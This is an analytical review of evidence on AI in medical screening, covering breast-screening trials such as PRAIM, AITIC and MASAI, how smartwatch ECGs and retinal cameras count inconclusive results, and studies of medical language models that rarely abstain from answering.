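In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues evaluated Vara's system in routine use between July 2021 and February 2023. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two of its authors work for Vara.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use Vara's viewing software or their usual viewer, and an exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's. For 59% of the women in that group, only one reader used it.

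Eisemann and colleagues estimate that the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that chance could explain.

Those figures depend on a large statistical correction. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the raw recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The correction was needed because radiologists could see the normal tags in their worklists before opening an exam. Some read the tagged exams in Vara's viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, which left the AI group with too few cancers. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based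 on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

Several alternative methods gave similar results, but some imbalance between the groups may remain. Among exams without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough to activate the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may have had slightly more cancers to find, unless the gap comes from differences between teams of radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the correction works. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis can't rule out a bias half as large as the estimated gain.

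### Where PRAIM's extra cancers came from

The safety net could account for most of the increase in detection. It was active for 3,959 exams in the AI group. In 2,233 of these, a radiologist had called the exam normal and so saw the warning. The radiologist then changed the decision in 1,077 exams, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 warnings. More than a third of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with about one in seven of all women recalled in the AI group.

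The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated total gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, since the other reader may have flagged some of the same exams, as happened in the 2022 simulation. But the count suggests that PRAIM found more cancers because the AI pointed them out, not because it showed radiologists which exams needed less attention.

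Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams that the AI had tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. At least one reader of each exam could see the tag. The AI had also scored the control group's exams, without showing anyone the results, and radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams that would have been tagged normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The numbers are small and unadjusted, but a lower rate in the AI group would be expected if the tag led some radiologists to look less carefully. This tendency to trust the AI, known as automation bias, could cause radiologists to miss cancers, though Eisemann and colleagues suggest it may also have helped to prevent unnecessary recalls.

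They also projected what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and the recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher, because only 20 of the 1,679 cancers would have been missed. The control group, whose readers could not see the tag, gives a higher estimate of the loss. By that estimate, a programme would miss one cancer for about every 8,600 readings it saved.

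The saving in time would be smaller than the saving in readings, because radiologists already read tagged exams faster. They averaged 39 seconds on a tagged exam and 67 seconds on any other, so tagged exams accounted for a little under half of their reading time.

The projection leaves out any cancer that the AI tagged as normal and both radiologists also missed. Such cancers would appear later as interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to count them after two to three years of follow-up, but do not appear to have published the results by December 2026.

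### Non-invasive cancers and overdiagnosis

About six in ten of the extra cancers found with AI in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The programme found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. Detection of invasive cancer rose less, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and the confidence interval for that change included no increase.

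Some cases of DCIS become invasive and others never cause harm. Finding a harmless one is overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she did not need. The whole-system identity does not capture this harm. Once a biopsy confirms the cancer, the case counts as a correct decision, even if the woman would have been better off undiagnosed.

Later screening rounds can help show whether the AI found dangerous cancers early or found mostly harmless ones. In the first case, the women in the AI group should have fewer interval cancers and fewer cancers at their next screen. In the second, those numbers should hardly change.

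The results for invasive cancers are also some reason for caution. Detection of grade 1 tumours, the least aggressive, rose by 30% with AI, while detection of grade 3 tumours, the most aggressive, fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. Both changes were only just statistically significant.

The warnings explain only part of the rise in DCIS. They led to 61 DCIS diagnoses, or about 0.2 per 1,000 women, whereas the estimated rise was 0.6 per 1,000. Radiologists may have looked more closely at exams that lacked a normal tag, or the two groups may have differed in ways that the correction missed.

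### Clearing low-risk exams without a reader

AITIC, a Spanish trial, measured the effect of leaving exams unread, which PRAIM had only projected. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Every exam went through standard double reading and, in parallel, a process in which the AI's "low risk" rating counted as a final normal result and two radiologists read the remaining exams with AI support.

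This paired design avoids the problem that weakened PRAIM, because the same women are on both sides of the comparison. Two radiologists also read each woman's mammogram in the usual way, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But the recall rate also rose, by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and failed its noninferiority test, so the trial could not rule out an increase larger than the preset limit. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

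In a group of this size, that means about 30 more cancers and about 220 more recalls, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. Under standard reading, about one recall in eight found a cancer, so the extra recalls found cancers at about the usual rate. A programme might accept that exchange if it is short of radiologists but has spare capacity for follow-up tests, and might not if waits for those tests are long.

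Exams that the AI cleared could not lead to a recall, so the whole increase came from the exams that radiologists read with AI support. The programme's rules may have contributed. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba screening programme, describes a system in which either reader can recall a woman and no conference can overrule a doubtful suspicion. Esperanza Elías-Cabot, who led AITIC, works in Córdoba, so AITIC may have followed the same rule. If it did, every false alarm that the AI prompted in one reader would have become a recall.

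In Denmark, however, recalls fell by about a fifth with AI-assisted reading, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the reading workload fell by a third.

AITIC's results also varied with the type of image. Some women had digital mammography, which takes flat X-ray images, and others had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices.

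| Change with the AI strategy | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | stable |
| Recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | stable |

With tomosynthesis, the AI strategy removed about two-thirds of the workload with little change in detection or recalls. With ordinary mammography, it saved a similar amount of work but increased both cancer detection and recalls, with about eight extra recalls per extra cancer detected. The results may differ because tomosynthesis slices already show much of what the AI would have flagged on a flat image. However, the comparison between image types is weaker than the one between reading strategies, because different women had each type.

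AITIC's main outcomes did not include interval cancers, and follow-up could add less here than in PRAIM because all the women had both kinds of reading. No separate group's later cancers would show the effect of the AI strategy, and a cancer that both strategies missed would count equally against each. Finding out whether the 30 or so extra cancers were dangerous ones caught early requires comparing two groups of women.

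### Allocating the second reading in Sweden

MASAI randomly assigned 105,915 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to screening in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each exam. Like AITIC, it used Transpara 1.7, which scores exams from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The AI also helped radiologists read the exams. They saw the risk score of every exam. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

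A radiologist therefore read every mammogram in MASAI. The AI cleared nobody by itself, so its coverage in the whole-system identity was zero. The trial tested whether a programme can drop most of its second readings, a much smaller step than dropping radiologists' readings altogether. AJMC (2026) quotes the investigators as saying the study does not support replacing health care professionals.

Lång and colleagues analysed data from the first 80,000 women to check that the procedure was safe to continue. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. The researchers estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

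The AI ranked the exams well. The 7% that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists found only six cancers in the 30,464 exams that scored 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 exams. Leaving these exams unread would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings. As in PRAIM, however, the radiologists knew that the AI had rated these exams low-risk, so an independent reader might have found more than six.

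Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the main results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
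| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The investigators had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the AI process passed its noninferiority test. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute difference equivalent to 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, with an interval from 70 fewer to 28 more. MASAI therefore gives good evidence that dropping most second readings did no great harm when AI supported the remaining ones, but it does not establish that interval cancers fell.

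The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening and a third from the uncertain fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers stay the same. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports 6.4 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group across the whole trial. If interval cancers had not changed, that difference would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%.

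The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other 1.2 may be cancers that would have been found at the next screening round or later, or overdiagnosed cancers that would never have caused harm. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* leans towards a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Such cancers are more likely to be dangerous than in situ ones, but some also grow too slowly to matter. MASAI covered a single screening round, so it could not show whether the AI group had fewer cancers at the next one.

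MASAI was also limited to one AI system, one type of mammography machine and one country, as breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). Its radiologists were mostly experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A programme with less experienced staff might lose more by dropping the second reading.

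### Separating referral from detection support

In PRAIM, AITIC and MASAI, the AI sorted screening exams to redirect radiologists' attention and also helped them see cancers. A hospital that bought only the sorting function could not expect the same results.

Leaving an exam unread, or having one person read it instead of two, cannot directly reveal a cancer, so the higher detection rates must have come from warnings, marks and scores, or from radiologists reading the remaining exams differently. Sorting can directly save work and prevent some false alarms, at the risk of missing cancers.

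Studies that used only one of the functions fit this account. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, lists a 2023 study by Dahlblom that used AI only to decide which exams reached the readers. Detection fell slightly and recalls fell by about a fifth. In a 2024 study by Elías-Cabot, also listed in the review, AI only supported detection, and both detection and recalls rose. AI-STREAM, a Korean study described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, gave AI detection support to radiologists reading alone.

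| Study | What the AI did | Cancers per 1,000, without and with AI | Recall rate, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlblom | sorting only | 8.6 and 8.2 | 3.6% and 2.8% |
| Elías-Cabot | detection support only | 5.8 and 9.0 | 5.4% and 6.1% |
| AI-STREAM | detection support only | 5.0 and 5.7 | no significant change |
| PRAIM | both | 5.7 and 6.7 | 3.8% and 3.7% |
| AITIC | both | 6.3 and 7.3 | 4.8% and 5.5% |
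| MASAI | both | 5.0 and 6.4 | 2.0% and 2.2% |

The recall rates for MASAI come from its first 80,000 women. Differences between rows may also reflect the studies' populations, equipment and designs. The 54% increase in the Elías-Cabot study is so far above the others that something besides the AI may have contributed. Even so, AI-STREAM's 14% gain without sorting is close to the gains in PRAIM and AITIC, which suggests that detection support alone can produce an increase of that size.

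Sorting may also help indirectly, by changing how radiologists read the exams. Lång and colleagues designed MASAI on the theory that radiologists will raise fewer false alarms when they know an exam is low-risk and miss fewer cancers when they know it is high-risk. If so, part of the benefit comes from telling radiologists why they were sent an exam, and would be lost if the AI assigned exams without showing its risk score. MASAI cannot test this theory because radiologists in the AI group always saw the score.

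A trial with four groups could separate these effects: ordinary double reading, double reading with AI marks, sorting without marks, and both together. A fifth group could receive sorted exams without knowing their scores. The trial would need a very large number of women, since 105,915 were too few to show whether interval cancers had fallen in a comparison of two groups. In November 2026, England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That might be large enough if the design tests sorting and marking separately.

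ScreenTrustMRI comes closer to isolating the effect of referral, because the AI sends women for a different test instead of helping to read mammograms. It selects women with negative mammograms whom it classifies as high risk. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The AI had selected both groups, so the comparison measures what the extra test adds.

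## Devices that return no result: smartwatch ECGs and retinal cameras

In the breast screening studies, a radiologist read the exams that the AI did not clear. When a watch used at home to record an electrocardiogram (ECG) displays "inconclusive", the wearer must decide alone whether to try again, call a doctor or ignore the result. Clinics face a similar decision when software cannot grade a photograph of the retina. For both devices, the published accuracy depends heavily on how researchers count the missing results.

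### Why a watch returns "inconclusive"

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. To check for it with a smartwatch, the wearer holds a finger of the opposite hand against the watch for 30 seconds while the watch records the heart's electrical activity. The watch records one view of the heart, called a lead, while a hospital ECG records twelve. The software labels the recording "atrial fibrillation" or "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm), or gives no classification.

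A smartwatch ECG can go unclassified because the recording is noisy, often from movement or tense muscles. The heart rate may also be outside the range the software accepts, which is 50 to 150 beats per minute for the Apple Watch, 50 to 120 for Samsung's watch and 50 to 100 for Withings's, according to *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025). Or the rhythm may be ambiguous, because the software relies mainly on uneven gaps between heartbeats to detect atrial fibrillation, and extra beats can make an otherwise normal rhythm uneven.

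Iqhrammullah and colleagues pooled the published studies and found that 15% of recordings were inconclusive (95% confidence interval 11% to 20%). The share was 20% for the Apple Watch, 16% for Withings and 14% for other brands. Apple accepts the widest range of heart rates of the three, so heart-rate limits cannot be the main reason for its higher share.

Poor signals do not explain most unclassified smartwatch ECGs. *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple watch and CART ring* (Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues, 2025) reports watch and hospital ECGs taken simultaneously from 483 heart patients at three UK hospitals. The Apple Watch left 97 recordings (20.1%) unclassified. It labelled 61 of these "inconclusive", rejected 24 because of heart rate and rejected 12 as poor recordings. Cardiologists rated about half of the 97 as high quality. The watch ran an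 early version of Apple's software with an upper heart-rate limit of 120 beats per minute, so newer versions may do better. In Apple's own tests, the unclassified share fell from 12.2% to 7.1% between versions, but independent studies have found higher shares.

### Three ways to score the same recordings

Researchers can exclude inconclusive results, count them as errors, or let people try again and score the later result. In 2025, a team at an Irish teaching hospital applied all three methods to Apple Watch recordings from 296 people. Sensitivity was 96.1% with inconclusive results excluded, 78.1% with them counted as errors, and 92.2% with up to three attempts. The team called the last method "intention to diagnose", although that term usually means counting inconclusive results as errors.

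The team also tested a neural network that produced 92% fewer inconclusive results than Apple's software and reached a sensitivity of 98.4%, even when its inconclusive results were counted as wrong. PulseAI, a maker of ECG software, funded the study, so that comparison needs independent confirmation. The funding does not cast doubt on the scoring method's effect on Apple's figures, which is simple arithmetic.

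In *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation*, Abu-Alrub, Strik and colleagues (2022) tested three watches on 100 patients with atrial fibrillation (AF) and 100 in sinus rhythm. Excluding unclassified recordings, the text reports a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 93% for the Apple Watch, but these two figures appear to be swapped. Among patients with AF, the watch classified 87 correctly and 7 incorrectly and gave no result for 6, so its sensitivity was 87 out of 94, or 92.6%. Among those in sinus rhythm, it classified 86 correctly and 1 incorrectly, a specificity of 98.9%. The table uses figures recalculated from the counts for all three watches.

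| Sensitivity / specificity | Inconclusive results left out | Counted as wrong | Repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish hospital, Apple | 96.1% / 97.9% | 78.1% / 81.0% | 92.2% / 91.0% |
| Briosa e Gala and colleagues, Apple | 84.8% / 91.7% | 69.1% / 72.6% | – |
| Abu-Alrub and colleagues, Apple | 92.6% / 98.9% | 87% / 86% | – |
| Abu-Alrub and colleagues, Samsung | 94.6% / 93.1% | 88% / 81% | – |
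| Abu-Alrub and colleagues, Withings | 97.5% / 96.4% | 78% / 80% | – |

The way inconclusive results are counted can reverse the ranking of products. In the 2022 study, the Withings watch has the highest sensitivity of the three when these results are left out and the lowest when they count as wrong. Of the 100 patients with AF, it gave no result for 20 and misclassified 2 as normal. The Apple Watch gave no result for 6 and misclassified 7 as normal. The Withings watch is safer than the Apple Watch if people without a result get another test, but less safe if they do nothing.

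Leaving out inconclusive results measures only how reliable the watch is when it gives an answer. Counting them as wrong is too harsh, because someone who sees "inconclusive" at least knows the question is still open, and a healthy person has not received a false alarm. Allowing repeats is closest to how people use a watch, and it can make a large difference. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* describes a Dutch study of patients awaiting a procedure to restore normal rhythm, in which the Apple Watch's sensitivity was 66.2% with unclassified recordings counted as wrong and 94.6% with repeats.

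At home, however, AF often comes and goes. If the first recording is inconclusive and a second one an hour later shows sinus rhythm, the second result may be correct even if the user was in AF during the first. Scoring only the second result would hide that missed episode.

Reviews of smartwatch studies can omit inconclusive results. Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, pooled 26 studies and reported a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. They defined right and wrong results only for recordings that the watch labelled as AF or sinus rhythm, and they acknowledge that some studies excluded patients with poor recordings. Iqhrammullah and colleagues reported a lower sensitivity of 86% for watch software and suggest that unreadable recordings may be one reason. The two reviews also covered different studies and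 sensors, so the way they scored unreadable recordings is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Who gets no result

Campo, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch*, found that a Withings watch gave no clear result for 20 of 100 patients with AF but only 4 of 113 in sinus rhythm. The odds of an inconclusive result were about four times as high for people over 65 as for younger people (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 15.09), and about four times as high for people with a previous diagnosis of AF as for those without one. Because abstention was far from random, the watch's accuracy among people who got a result may not be a fair estimate of its accuracy for everyone. Several of the researchers work for Withings, which had little to gain from these findings.

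AF does not always make abstention more likely, though. With the Apple Watch, Abu-Alrub and colleagues found unclassified recordings in 6% of patients with AF and 13% of those in sinus rhythm. In the UK study, the shares were similar: 19% of patients with AF and 21% of the rest. The watch in that study abstained most often on atrial flutter and atrial tachycardia, two related rhythm disorders, leaving 16 of 48 cases (33%) unclassified. Like patients with AF, those with flutter may need treatment to prevent a stroke.

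Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, followed patients at home for a year after ablation, a procedure that treats atrial fibrillation (AF) by destroying small areas of heart tissue. Patients could send Apple Watch recordings to the researchers. Of the first 1,093 recordings, 342 (31.3%) were unclassified, and experts found AF in 52% of those. Among the 119 labelled "high heart rate", 68 (57.1%) showed AF. AF often makes the heart race, so a device with an upper heart-rate limit can fail to return a result during the very episodes patients want to check.

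The 31.3% overstates how often the watch abstained, because patients were more likely to send recordings labelled AF, high heart rate or inconclusive. The trial's counts imply that about 13% of all the recordings, roughly 20,000 in total, were unclassified. But the share was 34% among recordings that patients had marked with symptoms, usually a rapid heartbeat. AF was also more likely in these recordings. The watch found it in 80% of those it classified, compared with 20% of classified recordings without marked symptoms.

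### Passing the recording to a doctor

Doctors can read most of the recordings that the software cannot. In the pooled data of Iqhrammullah and colleagues, doctors found only 5% difficult or impossible to interpret. In the Dutch study, review by doctors cut the unclassified share from 27.9% to 1.6%. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, a 2026 review, reports that European and American guidelines accept a single-lead ECG as proof of AF if a doctor has reviewed it. A doctor can therefore still diagnose AF from a recording that the software found inconclusive.

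Sending doctors only the unclassified recordings would leave most of the errors uncorrected. In the UK study, the Apple Watch misclassified 43 of the 386 patients for whom it gave a result, missing AF in 24 and raising 19 false alarms. It left 97 recordings (20%) unclassified, and doctors identified the rhythm correctly in 74 of them. If doctors had read only those 97, the watch and doctors together would have made up to 66 errors (13.7%). When doctors read all 483 recordings, they made 39 errors (8.1%) and missed AF in only 9 patients, so they were more reliable than the watch even on the recordings it classified.

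Patients at home mostly tried again instead of asking for help. In the ablation trial, they made another recording on the same day after 89% of unclassified results. Ahluwalia and colleagues report that 69% of these repeats gave a classification, although their published counts are also consistent with 45%. The median patient sent 1.9% of recordings for review, and 28% sent none. Unlike most watch owners, these patients had a dedicated address to write to and a team that aimed to reply within 72 hours.

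### Ungradable photographs of the retina

Software that screens for diabetic retinopathy usually checks the quality of each photograph before looking for disease. It may reject a photograph as "ungradable" because the image is blurred, the pupil is too small or a cataract has clouded the lens. Researchers can leave these patients out of the results, as they do with inconclusive ECGs, but many screening programmes refer them as if they had disease.

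Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have retinopathy that needs treatment. The software cannot grade the photographs of 30% of the people in each group. Among the rest, it detects 90% of those with the disease and clears 90% of those without it.

| Treatment of ungradable photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 90% | 126 |
| Counted as wrong | 63% | 63% | – |
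| Referred | 93% | 63% | 426 |

Referring everyone with an ungradable photograph protects people with disease, but it more than triples the number of referrals. Studies that exclude these people report neither effect. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 review, cites a survey of research in poorer countries that found about 31 studies had excluded ungradable images. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study from Liberia, also measured accuracy only among people with gradable photographs.

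A rate of 30% is realistic. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies that compared attendance after AI screening and after usual care.

| Setting | Ungradable images | What happened to them | Referred patients who attended, with AI and with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
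| US, young people | 0% | – | 64% and 22% |
| US, primary care | 29.4% | referred | 55% and 19% |
| US, university programme | 35.0% | referred | 36% and 12% |
| Thailand | 58.3% | referred | 89% and 71% |
| Rwanda | not given | excluded | 52% and 40% |
| China | not given | excluded | 78% and 58% |

The first and third studies both used IDx-DR software without drops to widen the pupils, but the ungradable share was 0% in one and 35% in the other. Young people tend to have clear lenses and wide pupils, which probably explains much of the difference. The ungradable rate at one clinic does not reliably predict the rate at another, even for the same product.

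Software can also abstain too rarely. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study at an Indian health centre, human graders could not grade the photographs of 50 of 686 eyes. The software rejected only 4 of those 50 and gave a result for the other 46, including all 21 with cataracts. The software's low ungradable rate, which could look like an advantage, came from grading photographs too unclear for people to judge.

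Even a correct abstention helps only if someone acts on it. Guidelines recommend referring patients whose retinal photographs are ungradable, but *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* describes a programme in which some doctors repeated the screening instead. Some patients learned only from their online records that their photographs were ungradable.

### From the Thai clinics to later programmes

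Thailand was an early test of this technology in ordinary clinics. It had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists, so unnecessary referrals were a serious burden. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance and the nurses' work, which tests on stored photographs could not have shown.

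A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The programme referred 2,412 of them (31.5%) for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images or poor vision. The combined figure does not show how many referrals came from abstention. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, reports that the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy.

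High sensitivity did not ensure that patients got care. According to the registry entry for a follow-up trial, *Implementation of an integrated system of artificial intelligence and referral tracking*, very few of the patients referred in an earlier Thai project at nine community hospitals saw a doctor. The Thai study in the table above tested a later system that sent patients text reminders before their appointments, and 89% attended. Leigh and colleagues give both 71% and 77% for attendance without AI. Because of the reminders, the improvement can't be credited to the AI alone. More than half of the images were still ungradable, although the clinics began using pupil-widening drops partway through the study.

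### Attendance and diagnosis after referral

In the whole-system identity, a missed appointment counts the same as a specialist overlooking the disease. In the example of 1,000 people, the clinic refers 93 of the 100 who need treatment. If 52% attend, as in the AI group in Rwanda, even a perfect specialist will diagnose only 48 of them. Widening the pupils and taking another photograph at the same visit avoids some of that loss, because the patient is still in the clinic.

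Across the six studies, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as after usual care (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). This average combines very different comparisons. In two of the American studies, usual care meant advising everyone with diabetes to have an eye examination, and people whose photographs show signs of disease have a stronger reason to go.

The Rwandan trial tested more cleanly how much speed matters. The AI read every patient's photographs, and the researchers randomly assigned the 275 patients who needed referral to hear the result immediately or after human grading three to five days later. Attendance was 51.5% with the immediate result and 39.6% with the delayed one, a barely statistically significant difference. Distance also matters. *From Algorithm to Care*, a 2026 paper on screening for glaucoma, another eye disease, cites a programme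 in the Indian state of Odisha where 58% of people referred from community sites attended, compared with 96% of those referred within the main hospital.

These rates may not apply to people with ungradable photographs. The Rwandan and Chinese studies excluded them, the American study of young people had none, and the other three studies combined them with patients who had signs of disease. People told that the camera could not get a clear picture may feel less urgency than people told that it found damage. Programmes could check this by reporting attendance separately for the two groups.

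They would also need to report what the specialists found. Researchers in northern India (*Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*) and Australia (*Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*) phoned referred patients to ask whether they had attended and what the diagnosis was. Such calls miss anyone who does not answer and rely on patients to remember the diagnosis correctly, so clinic records would be more reliable.

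Patients referred because their retinal photographs could not be graded may have an eye disease other than retinopathy. At the Indian health centre, 42% of the eyes that human graders could not grade had cataracts, which surgeons can usually treat. A programme that counted only retinopathy would record those referrals as false alarms even though the patients needed care. *From Algorithm to Care* recommends a separate route to clinical assessment for patients whose cataracts prevent a usable photograph.

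## Language models that may decline to diagnose

Whether a language model abstains can depend on how someone words the request, because the model writes its answer as text. Smartwatches and retinal cameras instead follow fixed rules for when to give no result.

Developers can give a model the option to abstain, either by including "abstain" in a list of answers or by stating the option in the instructions. They can also let it answer, measure how uncertain the answer is, and withhold it if the uncertainty is too high. The measure may be the probability the model assigned to the answer, the model's own rating of its confidence, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. Conformal prediction can turn the model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, but it needs a fixed list of candidates, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than free text.

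To change how often a model abstains, a hospital that uses an uncertainty score can move the threshold, while one that relies on an explicit option to decline has to reword the instruction or retrain the model. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model may express low confidence and still answer, so a reliable score does not guarantee abstention. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of uncertainty scores varies with the clinical specialty and the type of question.

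A model that withholds a diagnosis may decline to answer, which leaves the patient no closer to a diagnosis. It may ask for more information, which keeps the case with the model and lengthens the conversation. Or it may hand the case to a clinician, whose error rate then affects the outcome. Researchers often call all three abstention.

### An "abstain" option in exam questions

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions, and AMBOSS, a private question bank. They posed each question with and without an "abstain" option. They then had a language model delete the fact most important for reaching the answer, and posed the altered question both ways too.

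The tests covered small and medium-sized open models (Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Gemma 3 and MedGemma) and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini (July 2024), GPT-4o (August 2024), and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano (both April 2025). The table gives MedQA results for four of the tested models, prompted without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Altered questions: wrong, no option | Altered: wrong, with option | Altered: abstained | Unaltered: abstained |
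|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 46% | 45% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52% | 39% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 26% | 49% | 38% |

GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model and never abstained, even though it got about a third of the altered questions wrong. The other OpenAI models also have abstention rates of zero. These zeros may be unreliable, because the published tables also show zero for these models in conditions without an abstention option, and leave the same cells blank for most other models. Prompting the models for a "best effort" at the correct answer may also have discouraged abstention.

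Qwen 2.5 7B abstained often but not very selectively. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it would have wrongly answered about 63% of the altered questions it declined. Its error rate on all altered questions was 57%, so declining the same number at random would have avoided nearly as many errors.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option to abstain raises a model's uncertainty far more than deleting the key fact does. They measured uncertainty by the number of answers in the conformal set, so part of the increase comes from adding "abstain" as another possible answer. In some tests of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the sets already contained all five answers, and adding "abstain" raised the average from 5 to 6. For GPT-4.1 in the tests above, the option raised the average only from 1.94 to 2.05, while deleting the fact raised it to 2.65. Its probabilities reflected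 the missing information even though it never chose to abstain, so a hospital might do better to act on the measured uncertainty than to wait for the model to decline.

Human reviewers checked a small sample and judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered questions. The Qwen models abstained on only 5 of those 38.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from the choices, so that "I abstain" was the only sound option. Deleting a fact from the question could have left it answerable. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question itself.

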